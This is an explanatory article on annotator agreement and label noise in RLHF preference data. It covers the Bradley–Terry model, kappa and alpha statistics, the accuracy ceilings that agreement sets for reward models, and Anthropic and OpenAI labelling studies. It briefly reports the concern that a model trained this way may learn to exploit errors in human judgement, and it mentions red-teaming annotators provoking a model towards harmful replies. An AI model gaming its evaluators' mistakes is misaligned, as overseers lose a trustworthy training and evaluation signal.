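# Annotator agreement and label noise in preference data for dialogue, summarisation and code

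## What are preference labels, annotator agreement and label noise?

Preference data record which of two answers to the same request a person judged better. A language model writes the answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answer people would pick. Developers then use the reward model to train the first model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have applied it to chat assistants and to systems that summarise articles or write code.

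Preference data is useful because nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) present human feedback as a way to avoid writing such a formula by hand, which is difficult and tends to leave loopholes. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert adds that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

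Two careful annotators often choose differently between the same two answers, and neither choice may match what the researchers who hired them had in mind. The reward model learns from little besides those choices, so disagreement among annotators limits how accurate it can be. Kaufmann and colleagues also list a concern from the debate over the method, that a system trained this way may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

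### From a prompt to a reward model

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Reply A recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water. Reply B is longer and friendlier, but recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. An annotator, a person paid or recruited to judge pairs of replies, labels A as better (papers also say labeler, rater or crowdworker). Once labelled, the two replies form a preference pair, and the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

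Annotators often answer on a finer scale than "chosen" or "rejected". Lambert describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. He also describes an eight-point scale, used in early work on Anthropic's Claude, that has no middle and so forces the annotator to lean one way. He says that in practice almost everyone reduces the answers to chosen and rejected before training. This removes most of the information about how sure the annotator was.

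The reward model takes a prompt and one reply and returns a number, r. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers usually borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of this loss, given in the same form by *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025):

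loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model scores reply A at 1.2 and reply B at 0.4, it gives A a 69% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.37 when the annotator chooses A. If the annotator had clicked B by accident, the loss would be 1.17, and the next training step would push the two scores in the wrong direction, because the formula treats a misclick the same as a considered choice.

If seven out of ten annotators choose A over B, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.85 points. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states more generally that minimising the loss brings the predicted win probabilities as close as possible to the win rates among the human labels. When a pair has only one label, the model has to estimate the split from similar pairs.

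Sources disagree about what the score represents. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* describes approximating a "ground-truth reward function". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects that reading. It says that the model approximates human preferences, that the true reward stays unobserved, and that pooling many evaluators yields a score that depends on who took part and how the developers combined their answers. This disagreement affects whether a minority label can be called an error. A seven-to-three split produces the same 0.85-point lead whether all ten people were unsure or three of them firmly preferred the other item.

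Kaufmann and colleagues point out that learning the reward model separately from the system it will train lets developers test it on its own. The usual test counts how often the model scores the human-chosen output higher in labelled pairs it has not seen. Those labels also come from people, so annotator disagreement affects evaluation as well as training. It also sets an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach against single labels from a given group of annotators.

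### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two people choose the same output. Take two invented annotators who label the same 200 pairs:

| | Second annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses A | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| First annotator chooses B | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 150 pairs, or 75%. That sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree on half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of these statistics, explain it as the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

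κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator chooses each option. Both chose A half the time, so by chance they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Raw agreement was 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. When two annotators each split their choices evenly between two options, kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one.

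The shortcut fails when annotators choose one output much more often than the other. Suppose output A always comes from a strong model and output B from a weak one, and each annotator chooses A on 180 of the 200 pairs. They both choose A on 166 pairs, both choose B on 6, and disagree on the other 28. Raw agreement rises to 86%, but chance agreement rises much more, to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa drops to (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

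Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, although some writers treat it as a paradox. They argue that people who hardly looked could also agree on the common answer, so the real test is whether annotators agree on the rare one. Here the first annotator chose B on 20 pairs, and the second agreed on only six of them. With preference pairs in particular, kappa also depends on how the researchers code the choice. If they shuffle the outputs and record "left" or "right" instead of the model's name, the same judgements split almost evenly, and the same 86% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.72. Kappa also depends on which pairs the researchers filtered out before measuring agreement.

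Plain kappa counts every mismatch as equally bad, which suits a two-way choice but not a graded scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives each mismatch a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the two answers, and compares the total penalty with the total that chance would produce:

κ_w = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Suppose the two annotators may also answer "about the same". Over 200 pairs, they both choose A 60 times, both choose B 60 times and both choose a tie 8 times. On 64 pairs, one chooses a tie and the other picks a winner, and on 8 pairs they pick opposite winners. Each annotator chooses A 80 times, B 80 times and a tie 40 times. Raw agreement is 64% and unweighted kappa is 0.44. Weighted kappa is higher, at 0.70, because it counts a tie against a winner as only a quarter of the disagreement between opposite winners.

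Annotators can score well on weighted kappa and still disagree fairly often about the binary label that the reward model will train on, because weighted kappa penalises small differences lightly even when they change the winner. On an eight-point scale with no midpoint, two annotators who answer 4 and 5 pick opposite winners, but the penalty is only 1/49 because their answers are one step apart. Two who answer 5 and 8 pick the same winner, yet the penalty is 9/49.

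Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from all the annotators' pooled answers. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows that alpha works for any number of annotators, with missing labels, and for categories, ranks or numbers. This makes it convenient for preference data, where many annotators may each label only a few pairs. On the balanced table above, alpha is 0.501, slightly higher than kappa because it corrects for sample size. In one of the paper's examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095 because most of their answers fall in one category. In another, with four observers and twelve items, the same answers give an alpha of 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories and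 0.849 if they are treated as points on a numerical scale.

Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or a similar coefficient over kappa when a small sample with several labels per item represents a large dataset with one label per item, because the aim is then to estimate how well arbitrary annotators would agree, not how well these two did. They add that the numerical difference is usually small. They call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art", and conventions differ between fields. Many computational linguists have looked for 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions, while medical researchers generally accept values above 0.4. The balanced table's 0.5 would therefore be acceptable in medical research but too low for many computational linguists.

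### Agreement with whom?

Papers report agreement figures for three different comparisons, sometimes under the same word.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how closely annotators' labels match when they label the same pairs independently. Artstein and Poesio note that if annotators discuss hard cases or settle them by vote, the labels no longer show whether another group would reproduce the result.

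Annotator–researcher agreement compares the annotators' labels with those of the researchers who defined the task. It shows how well the researchers conveyed what they wanted. If the researchers also used it to decide whom to hire, a high figure partly reflects that selection. Researchers can also misjudge a pair, and close colleagues may agree with one another because they know the project's goals, regardless of what the written instructions say.

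A comparison with an external standard checks the labels against something other than the annotators' or researchers' own choices. For code, the standard can be an execution label, which comes from running the program against tests. For a summary, it can be the source article, at least on points of fact, and for a medical reply, it can be a physician's judgement. This comparison is the most direct check on correctness, but it is only as reliable as the standard, since tests, for example, can miss bugs.

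Inter-annotator agreement measures only how consistent annotators are with each other. Two annotators who have never washed wool may both prefer the friendlier reply about the jumper and both be wrong. If two people make independent errors, they agree on 82% of pairs whether each is right on 90% of them or wrong on 90%. Low agreement is more informative, because when two people choose differently on a pair that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

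Label noise means labels that differ from those a stated standard would give. The flip rate, written ε, is the probability that a label is the reverse of the standard's label. Both depend on the chosen standard. Suppose most annotators prefer a response that recommends a hot wash, but a textile expert prefers the alternative. A label favouring the hot wash is noise if the standard is the expert's judgement, but correct if the standard is the majority vote. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and for such pairs it is unclear whether "noise" is the right word.

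### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are slips, in which an annotator who could have told which output was better records the other one. In a dialogue task, an annotator might click the right-hand reply when they meant to click the left. Someone judging summaries of a long news story might skim it and miss that one summary swaps the company that sued with the company it sued. A programmer might misread "less than or equal to" in the code as "less than". Annotators would usually correct these mistakes if they looked again.

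Missing knowledge is harder to fix, because an annotator can read carefully and still be unable to tell which response is better. The jumper is an example from dialogue. In summarisation, an annotator who does not know that an appeal court can order a new trial may prefer a summary that wrongly says the defendant was cleared. In code, a reviewer with no security training may prefer the shorter of two database functions without noticing that it lets an attacker insert commands. People with the same gap in knowledge are also likely to err in the same direction, so inter-annotator agreement can be high despite these mistakes.

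Ambiguity in the pair or in the instructions lets careful, well-informed people choose differently without any of them being mistaken. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models, and no fact settles which is better. One summary may be brief and another complete, with no instruction about which quality matters more. A user who asks for a program to sort names may not mention capitalisation, and may receive one program that ignores it and one that does not.

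A single agreement figure does not separate these causes. Artstein warns, in a chapter on inter-annotator agreement, that an overall coefficient can hide variation that comes from difficult items or from differences between annotators. The 75% agreement in the balanced table could arise if every pair had a clear answer and each annotator made random errors on about 15% of them. It could also arise if everyone agreed on half the pairs because the answer was clear, and chose at random on the other half because it was ambiguous. Kappa is 0.5 in both cases. More careful annotators would raise agreement in the first case but not in the second.

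## How does annotator agreement limit the accuracy of a reward model?

A reward model predicts a single annotator's choice most accurately by picking the output that most annotators prefer. If 70% of them prefer summary A, a model that picks A matches a randomly drawn annotator 70% of the time. The model's maximum accuracy is therefore the share of annotators who prefer the more popular output, averaged over all pairs. Statisticians call one minus this maximum the Bayes error.

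Researchers can't measure that share when each pair has only one or two labels, but they can measure how often two annotators agree and use that rate to calculate bounds on the accuracy ceiling.

### One flip rate for every pair

In the simplest case every pair has a popular answer, and each annotator independently reverses it with the same probability ε. The standard here is the majority of the annotator pool. Two annotators agree when both give the popular answer or when both reverse it:

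a = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε + 2ε²

This is a quadratic in ε, and its smaller root is the flip rate (the larger root only swaps the names of the popular and unpopular answers):

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

A model that always gives the popular answer matches a single label with probability 1 − ε, so:

ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The two invented annotators agreed on 75% of their pairs. √0.5 is about 0.707, so the flip rate is 14.6% and the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy is 85.4%.

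### When some pairs are harder than others

Assuming that every label is equally likely to be flipped is convenient but unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each example its own error probability, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also varies the error probability. Its simulated annotators label a pair correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in quality and β is the annotators' skill. They do little better than chance when the outputs are nearly equal, and their overall error rate ranges from 5% to 38% depending on β.

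To allow for this, let q be the share of annotators on the popular side of a given pair, and let m = 2q − 1 be the lead of that side. A 70–30 split has a lead of 0.4, an even split has a lead of 0, and a unanimous pair has a lead of 1. Two annotators agree on the pair with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives:

a = (1 + mean of m²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + mean of m) / 2

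The lower limit follows because m lies between 0 and 1, so m² is never larger than m, and a is never larger than the ceiling. The upper limit follows because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (the difference is the variance). The mean of m is therefore at most √(2a − 1). Together:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at the top of this range when every pair has the same lead, and at the bottom when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. Of the two earlier explanations of 75% agreement, random slips therefore imply a ceiling of about 85%, and coin-tossing on half the pairs implies one of 75%.

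| Agreement (a) | Flip rate if equal for all pairs | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 24.5% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 16.1% | 73% | 83.9% |
| 83% | 9.4% | 83% | 90.6% |

The range is widest, at 12.5 points, when agreement is 62.5%, so an agreement figure in the low sixties says least about the ceiling.

The same inequality has been known in pattern recognition since *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967), which studied a rule that gives a new item the label of the most similar item already in the data. With enough data, the two items are practically identical, so the copied label behaves like a second annotator's label for the same item, and the rule's error rate approaches the rate at which two annotators disagree. Cover and Hart showed that this error rate lies between the Bayes error R* and 2R*(1 − R*). Substituting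 one minus the ceiling for R* and one minus a for the error rate gives the two limits above. Their proof needed some smoothness conditions, which *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed.

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy depends on the annotators as well as the pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an annotator who either follows the true preference probability or labels at random. If annotators label at random a fifth of the time, the majority's lead on every pair shrinks by a fifth, so a pair on which attentive people would be unanimous has a ceiling of 90%. More careful annotators would bring that ceiling back to 100%, but they would not raise the 50% ceiling on a pair that splits attentive people evenly.

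### Why a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other

The lower limit contradicts the common belief that inter-annotator agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, which was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016). *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) still describes language-model judges as "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling", although no model could score above agreement if it were a true upper bound.

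The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is at least the rate at which two annotators agree. Two annotators can disagree because of noise in either label, while a model that always gives the most popular answer disagrees with an annotator only when that annotator's label is noisy. If each label has a 16% chance of being flipped, two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and the model agrees with either of them on 84%.

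Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items positive or negative, with a probability that depended on a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple classifier trained on their pooled labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves. Since positive and negative labels were about equally common, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of roughly 67% and 58%. The classifier's result is within the formula's range for the ceiling, which is 58% to 70% here.

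The researchers then added complications to the simulation. Giving the two annotators different thresholds for a positive label increased the model's advantage, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also had an advantage in a setting the researchers consider realistic, where the annotators' kappa was 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly, and the model lacked a variable that mattered a little. It was at a disadvantage when the missing variable mattered more and the annotators were highly consistent with identical thresholds.

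That last case helps explain why people believe in the agreement ceiling. For years most models lacked something important that people used in their judgements, so they usually scored below human agreement. Richie and colleagues also found that agreement and model performance rise together, which can look as if low agreement limits performance. They add that the belief is flattering, since a model that reaches the supposed limit appears to have solved the task.

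When annotator agreement is 73%, the upper limit on a reward model's accuracy is 84%, so a score of 80% is no sign of error or cheating. A score of 88% would need an explanation. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that a score near or above the best achievable score may mean that the model trained on the test set. A small test set or a false assumption behind the limit could also produce such a score.

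### How noisy test labels hide true accuracy

Suppose a reward model gives the standard's answer on a share A of pairs, and the test labels are flipped at rate ε. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when it is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way:

observed accuracy = A(1 − ε) + (1 − A)ε

With a true accuracy A of 90% and a label error rate ε of 0.16, the observed accuracy is 0.756 + 0.016, or about 77%. A perfect model would score 84%. Anyone who took 77% as the true accuracy would think the model gets nearly one pair in four wrong, when it gets one in ten wrong.

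Noise also makes models look more alike. Each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2ε points to the observed score, or 0.68 points at this flip rate. A ten-point difference between two models therefore shrinks to about seven, and a model that is right 80% of the time scores about 70%. Small test sets make the remaining difference harder to detect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) evaluates its reward models on 500 held-out examples from each dataset, which gives a score of 77% a standard error of nearly two points. A true difference of three points between two models would shrink to about two, and sampling error could easily hide it.

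It is tempting to turn the formula round and recover the true accuracy:

A = (observed accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Correcting a reward model's measured accuracy for label noise works only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' flips. They are probably related, because hard pairs are hard for both. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels on the easy 80% of pairs and 40% on the hard 20%, which is 16% overall. A model that is always right on the easy pairs and right half the time on the hard ones has a true accuracy of 90%, but it agrees with only 82% of the labels. A correction based on the overall 16% rate would estimate its true accuracy at 97%.

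### What a majority vote of three should gain

If flips are independent and happen at rate ε, the majority of three annotators is wrong when exactly two of them flip or when all three do:

majority flip rate = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

At ε = 0.16, about 7% of majority labels are wrong, so the accuracy ceiling is 93% against majority labels, compared with 84% against single labels. The model that is right 90% of the time would now score about 84% instead of 77%. When annotators agree 63% of the time, voting cuts the label error rate from 24.5% to 15%.

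Taking the majority of three labels doesn't help when annotators are evenly split on a pair. With ε = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 again, so another panel of three is as likely to choose one output as the other. If 73% agreement comes from a mixture of unanimous and evenly split pairs, the reward model's accuracy ceiling is 73% against both single labels and the majority of three.

Researchers can test which description is more accurate by having two separate panels of three annotators label the same pairs. If every label has the same 16% chance of being flipped, the two panels' majority labels should match on about 87% of pairs. If the disagreement comes entirely from evenly split pairs, they should match on only 73%.

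Asking the same person twice can distinguish firm but opposed tastes from general indecision, which voting cannot do. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that when annotators have lasting differences, they disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier answers. If annotators had firm tastes and were evenly split, they would disagree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves 0% of the time. If everyone were undecided, both rates would be 50%.

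When annotators' tastes are split unevenly, taking a majority vote makes the labels more predictable, but the labels record less of what the minority wants. For example, if 70% of people firmly prefer the shorter of two summaries, a panel of three will choose it by majority vote 78% of the time.

### What breaks the assumptions

The bounds assume that annotators label independently, that the labels come from one population, and that every label picks a winner.

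Annotators who discuss pairs or rely on the same AI assistant agree more often than they would if they judged separately. Suppose two annotators would agree on 73% of pairs when working separately, but the second copies the first on a fifth of the pairs. Measured agreement rises to 78%, and the calculated ceiling on the reward model's accuracy becomes 78% to 88%. If the real ceiling is 73%, the bottom of the original range, even the new lower limit is too high.

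The one-population assumption is that both labels are random draws from the same pool. It fails when researchers measure agreement between two particular people of unequal reliability. If one never errs and the other errs on 30% of pairs, they agree on 70%, and the formula gives a ceiling of no more than 82%, but a model that is always right would match 85% of their labels on average.

Annotator agreement also fails to limit accuracy when the test labels come from a narrower group than the agreement figure does. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) covers models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. It argues that the usual agreement between raters does not limit accuracy on one well-known dataset, because a single team labelled it and a model can learn that team's habits. A reward model could likewise learn its annotators' habits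 if a few people supplied both its training and its test labels. Its test score would then be weak evidence of how well it predicts other people's preferences.

Ties are the most common complication. *MindTailor* (2026) cites human–human agreement from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of chatbot judgements as about 63% with ties included and 81% without. With ties excluded, the two-option formula applies and gives a ceiling of 81% to 89%. With ties included, there are three possible answers. The lower limit is still the agreement rate, *a*, but the upper limit becomes (1 + √(6a − 2))/3, or about 78%, compared with 75.5% from the two-option formula. A reward model that always picks a winner may not reach even 78%, because it gets every "tie" label wrong.

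Dropping ties removes mostly close calls, so the resulting ceiling on accuracy applies only to the easier judgements that remain. In the model for graded labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an annotator answers "about equal" when their sense of how much better one output is falls between two thresholds. With thresholds at −1 and +1, that happens on 46% of judgements when the two outputs have equal scores and on 10% when one leads by three points.

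### Shared bias and the researchers' own labels

A bias that annotators share does not change the agreement rate a, because q² + (1 − q)² stays the same when q and 1 − q are swapped. Suppose annotators favour the wrong answer on a tenth of the pairs because it is longer, and 16% of all labels are then flipped at random. Agreement is still 73%. A reward model that has learned the bias towards length scores 84% against their labels, the highest score possible. A model that gives the correct answer on every pair scores only 77%, because it disagrees with most annotators on that tenth. A developer who picked the model with the higher test score would therefore pick the biased one.

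*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy from how often they agree, even when the true answers are unknown. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as their accuracy squared. The average accuracy of a large pool of annotators is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate, or about 85% when agreement is 73%. Agreement sets no useful lower limit on accuracy.

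Their second result would let researchers treat a model's score against majority labels as a lower limit on its true accuracy. With two options, the result holds only if the model is right more often than not on the pairs where the majority label is wrong. That may be true when the majority's mistakes are accidental, but it is hard to believe for a reward model trained on labels from the same people, because the model could easily have learned their bias.

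A similar problem affects language models that judge responses in place of people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that such judges agree with one another more closely than they agree with humans. On a rubric for task quality, the best judge was about as close to people as people were to each other, but on the two more subjective rubrics it was much further away. The judges' agreement with one another was therefore a poor guide to their agreement with people.

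When the test labels come from the researchers who defined the task, their consistency sets the ceiling, and annotator–researcher agreement does not cap it. It does help to locate it. For each pair, take the annotators' lead and the researchers' lead, and count a lead as positive when it favours output A and negative when it favours B. Annotator–researcher agreement depends on the average product of the two leads, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits that product:

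(2a_AR − 1)² ≤ (2a_AA − 1)(2a_RR − 1)

Here a_AA is agreement among annotators, a_RR is agreement among researchers, and a_AR is agreement between the two groups. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 77% of the time, researchers must agree with each other at least 82% of the time. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach against the researchers' labels is then also at least 82%, even though annotators match those labels only 77% of the time.

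A reward model trained on the annotators' labels could reach the highest accuracy possible against the researchers' labels if both groups tended to favour the same output on every pair, because training averages out the annotators' random flips. It loses accuracy on pairs where the groups tend to favour different outputs. If the highest possible accuracy is 90% and the groups tend to favour different outputs on a tenth of otherwise similar pairs, a model that has learned the annotators' preferences perfectly scores 82%.

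*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared labels from two groups, the creators of the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and recruited experts, who had both judged the same 292 items. The groups disagreed substantially on individual items, yet their labels ranked the six chatbots identically. The rankings matched partly because there were so few chatbots; the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. A reward model has to predict the labels of individual items, so disagreement on those items matters more for it than agreement on rankings.

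### Estimating the ceiling directly

With many labels per pair, researchers can estimate the accuracy ceiling directly instead of a range. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) does this without training a classifier. Its method requires a soft label for each item, which is the probability that the item belongs to a given class. For preferences, this is the share of annotators who choose output A over output B. Averaging the smaller of the A and B shares over all pairs estimates the Bayes error.

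Accurate shares are hard to get. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the average of n independent labels is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with variance p(1 − p)/n. For a true split of 70–30, ten labels leave a standard error of 14 percentage points. Taking the larger share on each pair turns this random error into a consistent overestimate of the ceiling. For example, if three people label by tossing coins, the true ceiling is 50%, but they match their own majority 75% of the time on average because each toss counts towards that majority.

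*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same kind of error in emotion labels. It says that earlier work on annotator disagreement had neither measured the ceiling nor dealt with the bias from having few labels per item. Raw agreement avoids this bias because two independent labels per pair are enough to estimate a, but it gives only a range for the ceiling.

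One of the few measured ceilings for pairwise preferences comes from synthetic speech. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) calculated how often individual listeners agreed with the majority about which of two clips was better, using only pairs with a clear majority. They agreed 89% of the time for a dataset with many audible flaws, 84% for a second dataset, and 76% for clips from commercial systems. The 76% is probably too high as a ceiling for all the commercial pairs. Each had fifteen listeners, and fifteen people choosing at random would match their own majority about 60% of the time, even without selecting the clear pairs. When the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the two majorities agreed on only 53% of the commercial pairs, compared with 81% for the flawed clips. Majority voting therefore added almost nothing on the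 commercial clips, as the calculation for evenly split pairs predicts.

For text, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) plots the estimated probability that annotators prefer the more popular response in each pair, across several preference datasets, and uses these estimates to study how to assess annotators. If the estimates are accurate, their average is the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach when predicting individual annotators' choices.

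Checking such estimates against people requires several separate labels for each pair, which few public datasets have. An attempt to add PRISM and HelpSteer2 to the study of MT-Bench labels failed for this reason. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without identifying who gave them. Outsiders cannot calculate *a* from either release and have to rely on whatever agreement figures the datasets' creators published.

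## How often do annotators agree on which reply is more helpful or less harmful?

In studies published between 2022 and 2025, two people who judged the same pair of chat replies picked the same one roughly 60% to 90% of the time. The low end is only 10 percentage points above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Most of these studies selected or trained their annotators, so carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the spread. The studies differed in the kinds of pairs they used, the questions they asked and how they treated ties. The treatment of ties alone can change the agreement rate by nearly 20 percentage points.

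### Annotators and researchers at Anthropic

One of the lowest figures comes from the project behind Anthropic's first public preference dataset. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and their annotators chose the same reply only about 63% of the time. They called this agreement poor and noted that similar projects had done better.

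The annotators chatted with a language model, and at each turn they saw two possible replies and chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with a piece of work and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful reply so that they could push the conversation further in that direction. Reversing their choice gives the label for the less harmful reply.

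Choosing the more harmful of two replies also identifies the less harmful one. But a red-teamer's choice may also be influenced by which reply looks easier to exploit on the next turn, which a researcher reading the transcript afterwards has no reason to consider. Bai and colleagues regretted the design because they thought it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have annotators steer towards the better reply.

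Anthropic gave annotators no detailed definition of "helpful" or "harmful" and largely relied on their intuitions. It also didn't filter annotators by the quality of their labels. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the early data, and the researchers decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their messages were, conjecturing that people who wrote well would also judge well. The 63% agreement figure, which comes from a later check, gives this conjecture little support but doesn't refute it, because nobody measured how often the weaker writers agreed with the researchers.

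Some of the disagreement may come from annotators not checking facts. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred replies with broken web links, whereas a researcher who tried the link would have chosen the other reply.

The 63% agreement figure also excludes every comparison for which annotators recorded the weakest available preference, because Anthropic dropped these before building the dataset. Agreement across all the original comparisons would presumably have been lower.

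The check used about 320 pairs held back from training to compare the annotators, the researchers and a reward model trained on the annotators' choices. As expected, the reward model agreed most with the annotators. More surprisingly, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is a real but weak example of the effect that Richie and colleagues produced by simulation. With 320 pairs, a figure of 63% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the small difference could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

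People score higher on pairs that researchers chose to illustrate a point. Anthropic had earlier published a set of comparisons for which its researchers decided in advance which reply was better. Bai and colleagues cite a mean human score of 75% on that set, against 86% for their reward model. The model's most confident mistakes were on pairs that contrasted an honest "I don't know" with a polished answer containing errors.

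The 63% measures agreement between researchers and annotators, not agreement among annotators. If the researchers agreed with each other on 75% of pairs, the inequality that links the two kinds of figure implies that the annotators agreed with each other on at least 57%. The annotators could also have agreed on 90%, if they shared a standard that the researchers did not.

### Screened and unscreened annotators at OpenAI

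*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These annotators agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time.

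OpenAI's annotators each ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which gives 6 pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. Most prompts came from customers, and the annotators had to infer what the customer wanted. OpenAI asked them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removed some of the hardest cases.

OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, to see whether its results held for people who had produced none of the training data. Agreement in this group was 77.3 ± 1.3%, higher than one would expect without screening.

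The 4.7-point gap is probably not due to chance. It is about 2.4 standard errors if the margins are standard errors, and more if they are 95% margins. But pairs from one ranking are not independent, so the margins are too narrow if they were calculated as though each pair were a separate judgement.

Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the gap where they report it. The screening may have selected for something other than agreement on ordinary requests. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text, but about 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing and another 11% for brainstorming. Two people who are good at recognising slurs can still disagree about which of two short stories is better, and someone who considers how different readers might react could have more reasons to hesitate.

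The two groups may also have judged different material. The training annotators mostly ranked several replies from the same kind of model, which are likely to be close in quality. The second group compared outputs from different models in the final evaluations, and some of those models differed widely in quality. For example, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. OpenAI also told annotators to prioritise helpfulness during training when the criteria conflicted, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If the 77.3% came from those evaluations, easier pairs seem the most likely explanation.

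Either way, the result shows that people can reach this level of agreement without a screening test, but this doesn't mean that unscreened annotators are more accurate.

OpenAI had more trouble with harm. It first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It then asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

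### Asking about helpfulness and safety separately

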